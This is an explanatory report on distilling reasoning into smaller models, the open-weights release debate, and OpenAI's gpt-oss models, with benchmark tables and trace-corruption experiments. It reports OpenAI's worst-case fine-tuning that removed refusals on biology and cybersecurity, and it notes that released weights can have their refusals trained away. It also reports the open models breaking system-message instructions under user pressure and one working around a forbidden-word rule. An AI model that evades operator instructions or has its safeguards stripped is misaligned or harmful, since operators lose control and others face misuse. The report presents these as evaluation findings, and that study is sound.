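The optimists and pessimists also agree on more than it first appears. Both Ye and colleagues and Gudibande and colleagues think that pretraining supplies the knowledge and fine-tuning draws it out. The 2023 experiments used much weaker base models and trained the student models mostly on ordinary chat answers, which lack the long working of a reasoning trace. Gudibande and colleagues also found that imitation works for narrow skills, and competition mathematics is a fairly narrow skill. Four researchers co-wrote both *O1 Replication Journey* and *LIMO*, which came out less than three months apart.

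### New ability needs a strong base model and reinforcement learning

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that a 32-billion-parameter model did far better after learning from traces than after reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is an economical and effective way to make a small model reason, but that going beyond what existing models can do may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

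Ye and colleagues interpret R1 differently. They regard reinforcement learning as a computationally intensive search for good solutions, which a developer can skip by writing or selecting good solutions directly. That works for problems that someone has already solved in a form worth copying. It is much less useful for problems at the limit of what any person or model can do, because there are no solutions to copy yet. Finding a new way of reasoning may take much more work than passing it on.

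DeepSeek's comparison can't establish how much reinforcement learning a small model needs, because it covers only one training run on one model. That run fell short of distillation, but a longer run or a better starting model might have done better.

### Release is acceptable below a danger threshold

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) makes a conditional case for publishing weights. The argument runs roughly as follows:

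1. Once the weights are public, someone may fine-tune the model to cause harm, so the safety of the version that the developer releases is a poor guide to the risk.
2. The developer can carry out this harmful fine-tuning first, using better tools than most attackers have, and measure how capable the model becomes.
3. If even this version stays below a dangerous level of ability, and offers attackers little that existing open models don't, then releasing the model adds little risk.

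OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss-120b that would not refuse requests about biology or cybersecurity. It reported that neither reached the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. It said this finding informed its decision to release the model.

This argument could also count against a release, so it is more demanding than a general defence of openness. Its weakness is that the developer tests the model once, but the weights stay available permanently. In three years, attackers may have better training methods or combine the model with tools that didn't exist when it was tested. Comparing the model with existing open models is also a problem because each release raises the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk from a series of developers could add up to a large one.

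### Openness is valuable in itself

Mozilla (the maker of the Firefox browser), Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and the signatories of a July 2026 open letter all give openness much more weight from the outset.

In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues that concentrated control over AI is more dangerous than wide access to it, because people and institutions with competing interests keep each other in check. In one of his thought experiments, a single person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to find and fix their own weaknesses. He adds that defenders such as the police and the military have more computing power than criminals, so they can get more out of the same model. He concludes that the safest course is to distribute powerful AI widely, partly through open models.

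Zuckerberg wants American companies to lead in open models. He defends distillation as part of how open developers work, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI strategy* (2026).

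Mozilla makes a more practical case for open models. In a survey for its report on open-source AI, 30% of the developers who chose open models gave lower cost as their main reason and 28% gave privacy, according to Business Standard. The report also warns about dependence on a supplier. In June 2026, two of Anthropic's Claude models became unavailable for about 20 days after a US export-control order. A company running downloaded weights on its own machines would have kept access to its model.

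OpenAI also makes a research argument. It did not directly train the chain of thought in gpt-oss, hoping that outsiders would use it to study how to monitor a model's reasoning.

Meta has an obvious interest in open release, and critics called Zuckerberg's essay self-serving. But Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told reporters that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI, while calling him "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" (Fortune, 2026).

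The argument about defenders is stronger for software than for biology. A defender who finds a flaw in a program can fix it and millions of users can install the fix, but the human body has no equivalent. Zuckerberg accepts that biological risk calls for more humility and suggests controlling dangerous materials and speeding up the approval of treatments. He says that if harmful cases begin to appear, "we should adjust our strategy", but with an open model the adjustment could affect only later releases.

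### Release cannot be undone

Those who favor withholding weights point out that a developer can't recall a model it has published, cut off a user who misuses it, or stop anyone from training away its refusals. Open models also tend to catch up with closed ones fairly quickly, so a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model may well appear in an open one soon afterwards, without the monitoring that a closed developer can provide. On this view, developers should stop publishing weights before their models gain such abilities, because a short lag gives society little time to prepare.

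People on the other side accept much of this. OpenAI says attackers may fine-tune released weights. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be selective about its open releases because of the risks from superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). Earlier in 2026, Meta withheld the weights of its Muse Spark model on safety grounds before promising to open a version of it, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*.

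Anthropic keeps its Claude models closed, and its complaints about distillation are only indirectly relevant to this argument. Distillation could affect safety by shortening the lag between closed and open models. It also helps competitors, which would concern a closed developer even if the resulting models were harmless. A company can also oppose distillation without opposing open weights, as OpenAI does.

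The weakest step in this argument is from "irreversible" to "unsafe", because releasing a harmless model is irreversible too. The argument needs evidence that a particular model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, which calls for the kind of test that OpenAI proposes.

### How the two disputes cross

Better reasoning makes a model more useful to a hospital or a small business, and also to someone planning an attack. Whether o-series reasoning can be transferred to a smaller model therefore affects the argument about releasing that model openly.

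If Ye and colleagues are right, an open base model needs little further training to become a reasoning model. Muennighoff and colleagues did their fine-tuning in 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about seven GPU hours, which would cost $14 at the rental price DeepSeek assumes. A developer that published a base model but withheld the reasoning version would therefore gain very little safety, and any test of the base model's risks would have to start by training it to reason.

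Gudibande and colleagues' results suggest that small open models are less capable overall than they seem. This is only limited reassurance, because an attacker may need just one skill, and imitation transfers narrow skills best. Their imitation models also learned to refuse certain requests, as ChatGPT does, and became less toxic, so a small model trained on a cautious model's outputs may start out cautious. But further fine-tuning can remove refusals, so this offers little protection against a determined attacker.

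DeepSeek suggests that new reasoning ability requires stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. If so, probably only a few organisations can afford to produce it, and their decisions about release matter far more than anyone else's, because once one of them publishes a strong model, many others can use it to train smaller ones.

A model's small size adds to both the benefit and the risk of releasing it openly. Meta's Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory, but Meta's engineers reduced this to under 20. It can now run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). People who run it this way can keep their data entirely private, but no hosting company can notice misuse.

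### The disputed questions

Most of the disagreement comes down to five questions:

- What does the student learn? It may learn a general way of using its knowledge, or only the style of its teacher and the skills in its training data. Another mathematics exam can't distinguish these possibilities for a student of mathematics traces, but tests in other subjects can.
- How small can the student be? Everyone agrees that the base model matters, but none of the arguments gives a minimum size. A smaller model holds less knowledge, so even Ye and colleagues' hypothesis implies a limit somewhere.
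- Do hidden traces matter? If a thousand traces are enough, a closed developer has to prevent almost every leak, and an open teacher makes even that pointless. If a student needs hundreds of thousands of traces from the very best model, hiding them may delay competitors. In August 2026, researchers reported similarities between the outputs of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the hidden reasoning of closed American models, but they could not establish that distillation was the cause, according to The Indian Express.
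- How large is the lag? Mozilla puts the average gap on leading benchmarks at 3.3 percentage points, while Zuckerberg talks about innovations spreading within months. A gap in points says little about time unless one knows how fast scores are rising.
- Does the lag reduce risk? It can help only if someone uses the time. Zuckerberg wants laboratories to give the government early versions of new models so that it can secure critical systems, and he considers even a two-month lead over competitors valuable. Two months might be enough to fix a serious software flaw, but it is not enough to develop a vaccine and distribute it.

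## OpenAI's own test case: the gpt-oss models

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two reasoning models that anyone can download. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. They are also the most direct test of whether o-series reasoning can be carried over into a smaller open model, because OpenAI trained them with much the same method as the o-series, published their sizes and compared them with o3-mini, o4-mini and o3.

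OpenAI also had the resources that outsiders lack, including the hidden reasoning of its own models, so its failure would have been strong evidence that the reasoning ability needs a large model. Its success doesn't show that outsiders could do the same.

### Fitting the models onto one machine

Both models are mixtures of experts. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger has 116.8 billion parameters in 36 layers and the smaller has 20.9 billion in 24 layers. Each layer contains 128 experts in the larger model and 32 in the smaller. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the top four run, so 5.1 billion parameters are active per token in the larger model and 3.6 billion in the smaller. The larger model therefore stores 5.6 times as many parameters but does only about 1.4 times as much arithmetic per token.

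At 16 bits per parameter, the larger model would take up about 234 gigabytes. OpenAI stored the experts, which hold over 90% of the parameters, at 4.25 bits per parameter, which reduces them to about 61 gigabytes. If the other parameters stay at 16 bits, the whole model takes up about 65 gigabytes, which matches the size of the published file. The larger model therefore fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs on machines with 16. OpenAI did the reasoning training with the experts in this format instead of compressing a finished model, so the published scores should already reflect any accuracy lost to the lower precision.

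Long chains of thought need memory as well. A language model refers back to earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, for which it keeps two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each earlier token in each layer. OpenAI used two established techniques to reduce this. Every second layer looks back only 128 tokens, and the 64 attention heads in each layer (the units that do the looking back) share eight sets of keys and values between them. With 16 bits per number, the cost for gpt-oss-20b comes to:

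8 sets × 64 numbers × 2 lists × 2 bytes × 12 layers ≈ 25 kilobytes per token

A 20,000-token chain of thought then takes up about half a gigabyte. Without the two techniques, it would take up nearly 8 gigabytes and would not fit on a 16-gigabyte machine, since the model itself fills nearly 14.

Training the larger model took 2.1 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, and the smaller one needed almost ten times fewer. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumes for its own GPUs, the larger run would have cost about $4.2 million. This excludes failed experiments and the training of any model that served as a teacher.

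When the smaller model does worse than the larger one, its size may not be the only reason. The larger model needs only 1.4 times as much arithmetic per token, which is too little to explain the difference in computing time, so OpenAI probably also trained it on several times as much text.

### What OpenAI has said about the training

OpenAI pretrained both models on trillions of tokens of mostly English text, with a focus on science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge. It filtered out harmful material, especially on biological weapons. The models' knowledge ends in June 2024.

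For the next stage, OpenAI says it used "similar CoT RL techniques as OpenAI o3", meaning reinforcement learning on chains of thought. Its launch post compares the process to o4-mini's and describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with a lot of computation. The training problems came from programming, mathematics, science and other fields. OpenAI also taught the models to search the web, run Python, call developer-supplied functions, and reason at low, medium or high effort.

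Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) posted the paper version three days after the release, and write in its abstract that OpenAI trained the models using "large-scale distillation and reinforcement learning". In its account of the training, OpenAI doesn't say how much of the final ability came from each method. It also doesn't name a teacher, or say whether the models learned from a teacher's traces or had a teacher score their own attempts. It has not published the training data.

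The missing information limits what the test can show. If o3 was the teacher, gpt-oss learned from reasoning that OpenAI hides, and its success is weak evidence of what outsiders could do without that text. If its reasoning ability came mostly from reinforcement learning, outsiders have a better chance of matching it, since DeepSeek has published a method of that kind. The supervised step could have included fine-tuning on a teacher's traces, as it did in DeepSeek's pipeline, but this is a guess.

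Anyone can read gpt-oss's reasoning, which can look odd because OpenAI did not train it directly. In one example from the launch post, a developer's instructions forbid gpt-oss-120b from using the word "5" in any form. The model writes "5" freely in its reasoning, then counts to "about 4.9" in its answer. Developers can collect as many reasoning traces from gpt-oss as they want and use them to train other models, as Yan and colleagues did.

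### Scores against the o-series

The table compares the models at high reasoning effort, with one attempt per problem. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many college subjects, and MMMLU is a professional translation of it into 14 languages. Tau-Bench Retail tests whether a model can handle customer requests by calling the right functions. Most figures come from OpenAI's model card. o4-mini's scores without tools on AIME and Humanity's Last Exam date from its launch. A dash marks a missing figure.

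| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | o3-mini | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, no tools | 91.7% | 92.5% | 86.5% | 92.7% | – |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 98.7% | 97.9% | – | 99.5% | 98.4% |
| Codeforces, no tools | 2230 | 2463 | 2073 | – | – |
| Codeforces, with tools | 2516 | 2622 | – | 2719 | 2706 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.7% | 62.4% | 49.3% | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| Tau-Bench Retail | 54.8% | 67.8% | 57.6% | 65.6% | 70.4% |
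| GPQA Diamond, no tools | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.0% | 81.4% | 83.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 10.9% | 14.9% | 13.4% | 14.3% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 17.3% | 19.0% | – | 17.7% | 24.9% |
| MMLU | 85.3% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| MMMLU, average | 75.7% | 81.3% | 80.7% | 85.2% | 88.8% |

Tools make a large difference to scores, so only scores from the same row are comparable. OpenAI's AIME chart puts o3-mini's score without tools next to the other models' scores with them. This makes gpt-oss-120b look 11 points better than o3-mini on the 2025 exam, but the difference is 6 points when neither model uses tools.

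Mathematical ability carried over almost completely. Without tools, both gpt-oss models come within about a point of o4-mini on AIME 2025, a difference too small to matter on such a short exam. Leaked questions in the pretraining data are unlikely to explain this, because the exam took place in February 2025, eight months after the models' knowledge cutoff. The smaller model did about equally well on the 2024 exam, scoring 92.1%.

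Programming is harder to judge. In programming contests with tools, gpt-oss-120b is 97 Elo points behind o4-mini, so o4-mini would be expected to finish ahead about 64% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified it trails by 5.7 points, but OpenAI ran o4-mini with a context window of 256,000 tokens, which it says improved the result by about 3%, while gpt-oss can handle only about half that length. The benchmark also has faulty tests, which is another reason not to read much into a gap of this size.

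On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-20b scores 71.5%, between the early o-series models o1-mini (60.0%) and o1 (77.3%). It easily beats o1 in mathematics. The larger gpt-oss model beats o1 in both science and mathematics.

OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to use images in their reasoning, for example by rotating or enlarging a photo of a whiteboard. This ability did not carry over to the gpt-oss models, which accept only text.

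### How far longer reasoning makes up for size

OpenAI thinks the models are good at mathematics because they use very long chains of thought effectively. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b writes more than 20,000 tokens on average for each AIME problem, which takes nearly seven minutes at 50 tokens a second. Longer chains of thought bring diminishing returns, because accuracy on most tests rises by roughly the same amount each time the length doubles.

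The smaller model can outscore the larger one if it is given more time to think. On AIME 2025 without tools, gpt-oss-20b scores 72.1% at medium effort, while gpt-oss-120b scores 50.4% at low effort. The next table shows the larger model's lead when both use the same effort and no tools. The Codeforces row is in Elo points and the others are in percentage points.

| Lead of gpt-oss-120b over gpt-oss-20b | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
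|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 10.3 | 7.1 | 8.6 |
| MMLU | 5.5 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| MMMLU, average | 7.1 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Codeforces | 229 | 207 | 233 |

On AIME, the larger model's lead almost disappears as both models reason for longer. This may be partly because a model that already scores above 90% has little room to improve, so the result may overstate how far longer reasoning makes up for smaller size in mathematics. On Codeforces, where Elo ratings have no maximum, the gap hardly changes even though both models gain more than 850 points between low and high effort. A lead of 233 Elo points is substantial, since the larger model would be expected to finish ahead about 79% of the time.

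Longer reasoning improves the smaller model's scores on almost everything and brings its competition mathematics up to o4-mini's level. But it also raises the larger model's scores, and outside AIME most of the gap between the two remains.

Giving both models web search and code execution raises gpt-oss-20b's score on Humanity's Last Exam at high effort from 10.9% to 17.3% and shrinks the larger model's lead from 4.0 points to 1.7. On Codeforces, a terminal cuts the lead by more than half, to 106 points. But the model has to reason well enough to use the tool. At low effort, the terminal lowers gpt-oss-20b's rating from 1366 to 1251.

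### Facts, languages and instructions

The models' limited knowledge is clearest when they have to recall facts without searching for them. SimpleQA tests this with about four thousand short factual questions, and PersonQA with questions about people. OpenAI defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of questions the model answers incorrectly.

| Test and result | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini |
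|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, correct | 6.7% | 16.8% | 23.4% |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 91.4% | 78.2% | 75.0% |
| PersonQA, correct | 15.5% | 29.8% | 35.6% |
| PersonQA, hallucination rate | 53.2% | 49.1% | 36.1% |

OpenAI says it expected this, because smaller models have less knowledge of the world and tend to hallucinate more. The figures suggest that the open models also often give wrong answers instead of leaving questions unanswered. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's correct and incorrect answers add up to 98%, so it left only about 2% of the questions unanswered, although it got fewer than one in fourteen right. o4-mini left no more unanswered, and its hallucination rate was lower only because it got more answers right. On PersonQA, however, gpt-oss-120b left 21% unanswered and o4-mini 28%, so the open model answered more questions even though it got fewer right.

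Languages follow a similar pattern, but the averages in the main table don't show how much the gaps vary. In Spanish, o3 scores 91.1%, gpt-oss-120b 85.9% and gpt-oss-20b 81.2%. In Yoruba, a West African language, the same models score 78.0%, 62.4% and 50.1%. The gap between o3 and gpt-oss-20b is almost three times as wide in Yoruba as in Spanish. Size probably doesn't fully explain this, since OpenAI trained gpt-oss mostly on English text. A small model trained on more Yoruba might do much better.

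Health is a partial exception. HealthBench grades a model's replies in realistic medical conversations, which seem to require a lot of knowledge. gpt-oss-120b scores 57.6%, well above o4-mini's 50.1% and close to o3's 59.8%. gpt-oss-20b scores 42.5%, just above o1's 41.8%. OpenAI points out that gpt-oss-20b is "significantly smaller" than o1, one of the few things it has made public about an o-series model's size. But on the part of HealthBench that several physicians have validated, gpt-oss-20b scores 82.6%, behind both o1 and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

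Both open models were also worse than o4-mini at following the higher-priority instructions when two sets conflict. In one test, the system message (the operator's standing instructions) forbids the model to write "access granted" unless a secret condition holds, and the user tries to make it do so anyway. o4-mini passed 91.7% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 78.0%, and gpt-oss-20b 63.9%. OpenAI doesn't know why the open models did worse. They were about as good as o4-mini at refusing harmful requests disguised with known tricks, so the weakness isn't a general failure of their safety training.

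### Whether gpt-oss matches o4-mini

In the model card, OpenAI says gpt-oss-120b "surpasses" o3-mini and "approaches" o4-mini. OpenAI makes a stronger claim in the launch post, published the same day, saying the model "matches or exceeds" o4-mini on Codeforces, MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam and Tau-Bench, and does even better on HealthBench and AIME.

The scores partly support that claim. gpt-oss-120b beats o4-mini on Humanity's Last Exam, Tau-Bench Retail and HealthBench. It trails on Codeforces and MMLU, and on both years' AIME when the models can use tools. On AIME 2025 without tools, the two are effectively tied, with o4-mini ahead by 0.2 points. The post makes a similar claim for gpt-oss-20b against o3-mini, which holds for mathematics, Codeforces and HealthBench. gpt-oss-20b is slightly worse on MMLU and Tau-Bench, and on Humanity's Last Exam without tools.

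The card's wording is the better description. gpt-oss-120b outperforms o3-mini in every row of the main table that scores both models. Its scores are closer to o4-mini's than to o3-mini's in mathematics, software and science, about halfway between the two on MMLU, and barely above o3-mini's in languages other than English.

OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, on its own models, so the comparison has no independent check. The outside experts it consulted before the release reviewed its worst-case fine-tuning, not these scores. Because the weights are public, anyone can repeat the gpt-oss tests, but they need to follow OpenAI's message format closely, which includes deleting the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. A careless setup could make the models look worse than they are. OpenAI has withdrawn o3-mini and o4-mini, so outside evaluators have to rely on older scores for those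 two models.

### The delay, and the lack of a successor

gpt-oss came out 111 days after o4-mini and o3, and 186 days after o3-mini. It also came 168 days after Altman's poll. OpenAI delivered roughly the o3-mini-level model that was leading there, and in mathematics it did so with a model small enough for a good laptop, though still too big for most phones.

These intervals are a poor guide to how long an outsider would need, because they reflect when OpenAI chose to publish. OpenAI could have begun work before o4-mini came out, and it didn't have to rediscover its own method. The intervals also measure only the lag behind the o-series, not behind GPT-5, a stronger closed model that OpenAI launched in the same month as gpt-oss.

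OpenAI does not appear to have released a newer general-purpose reasoning model with open weights since then. In October 2025 it announced two more open reasoning models of the same sizes in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), but these are versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to classify content according to a developer's safety policy. In 2026 it released Privacy Filter, an open model that finds personal details in text so that users can remove them, according to LLM Reference's *OpenAI Privacy Filter Models by OpenAI* (2026). In June 2026, OpenAI's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face still presented the two gpt-oss models as its new open-weight language models. OpenAI's website lists GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and several other closed models among its releases from 9 July to 4 November 2026, but no open model.

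## What a student model learns from a teacher's reasoning traces

When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it could use the hidden reasoning of its own models. Researchers outside the company have had to rely on other teacher models, and have been training students on them since the autumn of 2024. These students score well on mathematics exams, but it is less clear what they have learned. Several groups have tried to find out by deliberately damaging the traces or by giving a model hundreds of attempts at the same problem.

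### The outside reproductions

Huang and colleagues published their experiment in November 2024, about ten weeks after o1-preview came out. They prompted o1 through the API to write long solutions, collected tens of thousands of them, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an Alibaba mathematics model, on them. The fine-tuned model solved 13 of the 30 problems across the two versions of the 2024 AIME, one more than o1-preview but eight fewer than o1-mini. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because researchers outside OpenAI could soon use open reasoning models as better teachers.

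*Sky-T1*, a January 2025 post by the NovaSky team at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a cheaper attempt. The teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, and the student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size. The student's AIME 2024 score rose from 16.7% to 43.3% after training on 17,000 traces. The training took 19 hours on eight GPUs and cost about $450, not counting the traces, the team's earlier attempts with smaller students, or Alibaba's spending on both models.

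*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) is the same group's later paper on this work, which by then could also use traces from R1. The table compares these models with the better-known ones that followed. s1's score includes the effect of a technique that forces the model to keep reasoning when it would otherwise stop.

| Model | Teacher | Training examples | AIME 2024 |
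|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 72B | o1 | Tens of thousands | 43.3% |
| Sky-T1, 32B | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3% |
| Li and colleagues, 32B | R1 | 17,000 | 56.7% |
| s1, 32B | Google's Gemini | 1,000 | 56.7% |
| LIMO, 32B | R1 and others | 817 | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek's distilled R1, 32B | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% |
| Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron, 32B | R1, May 2025 version | 5 million | 89.2% |

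All six 32-billion-parameter students come from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, so the large differences between them must come mainly from the training. DeepSeek's student scores within two points of o1's 74%, and Nvidia's scores well above it. OpenThoughts, an open data project, found a similar effect with a smaller student. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.2 million traces from QwQ-32B scored 53% on AIME 2025, about 15 points above DeepSeek's distilled model of that size.

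The table can't separate the effect of more traces from the effect of a better teacher, because the groups also chose different problems. Li and colleagues come closer to separating them. With 17,000 traces from each teacher, their student scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 when taught by R1 and 33.3% when taught by QwQ. They also varied the number of R1 traces from 4,000 to 64,000. The first 16,000 raised the student's average over five mathematics and programming tests from 54.2% to 69.4%, and further traces still helped, but by less.

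### What one exam question is worth

The test has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. Many claims about these models depend on two or three questions, so it helps to know how much a score would change if someone ran the same model again.

Suppose a model always solves 10 of the 30 problems, never solves 14, and has an even chance on the other 6. On average it solves 13, or 43.3%, but the standard deviation from run to run is:

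√(6 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.22 questions, or 4.1 points

Two runs of this model would score differently 77% of the time, so a one-question difference is no evidence that Huang and colleagues' student was better than o1-preview.

Averaging 16 runs cuts the standard deviation to about one point, and careful evaluators do something like this. But averaging doesn't remove the error that comes from using only 30 questions, a small sample of those an examiner might have set. For a model that solves 43% of such questions in the long run, the standard error from this sampling is √(0.433 × 0.567 ÷ 30), or about 9 points. This error matters less when two models are compared on the same exam, because both are tested on the same easy and hard questions.

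When NovaSky added programming traces to its mathematics traces, the AIME score fell from 43.3% to 36.7%. In its post, the team suggests that the two subjects call for different styles of reasoning, and reports that a better mixture brought the score back to 43.3%. This may be right, but the fall and the recovery were each only two questions. NovaSky's own figures for QwQ differ by five questions, with 50.0% in the post and 33.3% in the paper, though different settings may account for some of that gap.

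This objection does not apply to the large results. Sky-T1 went from 5 correct answers to 13, far more than chance variation between runs would produce.

### Training on damaged traces

A reasoning trace contains facts and calculations. It also has a structure, in which each step follows from earlier ones and the teacher sometimes goes back to fix a mistake. Li and colleagues tested which of the two the student needed. They took 4,618 QwQ traces that reached the right answer, damaged either the content or the structure, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each damaged version.

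They damaged the content by swapping digits for random ones, deleting sentences containing words such as "wait", or using traces with wrong final answers. They damaged the order by having another model divide each trace into steps, then shuffling the steps, deleting them, or replacing them with steps from other problems. They left the tidy solution at the end of each trace unchanged. The average below covers the two tests shown plus AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench.

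| Traces used for training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 84.8% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Correct and undamaged | 89.2% | 40.0% | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 88.6% | 30.0% | 63.1% |
| "Wait" and similar sentences removed | 86.6% | 33.3% | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits random | 85.6% | 30.0% | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 5.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
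| All steps shuffled | 81.8% | 23.3% | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted | 79.2% | 13.3% | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced | 77.0% | 10.0% | 44.5% |

Shuffling the steps in the traces eliminated the student's entire gain in mathematics, although every step was still there. The student trained on shuffled traces still copied the style of a reasoning model, writing long answers with many reflective phrases. Over 92% of its answers began with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider.

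Wrong final answers did much less harm. Li and colleagues stress that the average fell by only 3.2 points, but that is a third of the 9.6 points that training on correct traces had added. However, about 2.5 of those 3.2 points come from three AIME questions. MATH500 is a steadier guide because it has 500 problems. Wrong answers lowered the MATH500 score by 0.6 points and shuffling lowered it by 7.4, so the difference looks real.

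The paper's subtitle, that structure matters and content doesn't, is too strong. A student trained on traces with 70% of the digits randomized gained less than one point on MATH500, and one trained on traces with all digits randomized could barely do mathematics. Structure and content also can't be cleanly separated, because shuffling the steps makes a step's content wrong too if it uses a result that now appears later. The student seems to need text in which each step follows from what came before, but it can tolerate a fair number of mistakes in the details.

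In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of the wrong-answer result. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, which produced 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 wrong ones. They then trained copies of four student models on either the correct or the wrong traces and scored them on five mathematics tests, averaging over 16 attempts per problem.

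| Student | Before training | After correct traces | After wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

Training on the wrong traces preserved 94.7% of the gain across these runs and a second set that used a different loss. Llama, the only student model not from Alibaba, kept less, about 79% in the runs shown here.

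The students did not simply memorise the mistakes. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems it had trained on. After training on thousands of wrong traces, it solved 34.6% of the problems, up from about 13% before training. A version trained on correct traces solved 36.4%.

In another experiment, they trained larger students, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, each only on problems it could already solve at least seven times out of eight. This left 444 problems for one student and 643 for the other, with many traces for each problem. Both students improved nearly as much as copies trained on 3,000 random problems. Learning new answers can't explain this improvement, because the students could already find nearly all the answers.

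Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation mainly teaches a model to organise what it already knows into step-by-step reasoning. An earlier result from Li and colleagues supports this. Their student model did about as well with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which updates fewer than 5% as many parameters as the model has, as with full fine-tuning. LoRA usually does worse than full fine-tuning when a model has to learn a lot of new knowledge.

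These results don't show that training on nonsense would work as well. The wrong traces came from a competent model, and many contain one mistake in an otherwise sensible argument. In the paper's example, the solution starts a product at the second term instead of the first but does everything else correctly. The wrong traces also come more often from harder problems, so the two training sets differ in difficulty as well as correctness. Most of the traces were short, at about 1,300 tokens, though the result held with longer ones. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 46.5% after training on long correct traces and 44.4% after training on long wrong ones.

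### New ability or better odds

If a student mostly learns to use what it already has, it might not be gaining any new ability. It might only be giving answers more reliably that it could already reach now and then. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, can help to tell these apart. For a single problem, if p is the chance that one attempt succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

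If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 99.4%. Training that raises the chance per attempt to 80% would look like a new ability on an exam, even though the model could already have found the answer given enough attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, comparing each with its starting model in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher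 than its trained version at k = 128. In one of the researchers' own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling.

Some of the base model's correct answers might be lucky guesses. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would get 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 tries. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the base model's correct answers to the AIME problems it almost always failed. Of the six clear cases, five included at least one sound chain of reasoning. The results were similar in programming, where luck is less likely to explain success because a random program almost never passes a set of tests.

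"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that current reinforcement learning doesn't take a model beyond what its base model can already do, but that distillation can. DeepSeek's distilled model with 7 billion parameters solved clearly more problems than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its starting model, at every number of attempts per problem tested.

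Yu and colleagues' figures suggest that much of the single-attempt improvement from distillation comes from students more reliably solving problems they could already solve sometimes, but that they also solve some problems they had previously failed 16 times in a row. For the four students in the table above, training on correct traces raised the average single-attempt score from 15.9% to 34.4%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 54.7% to 64.0%.

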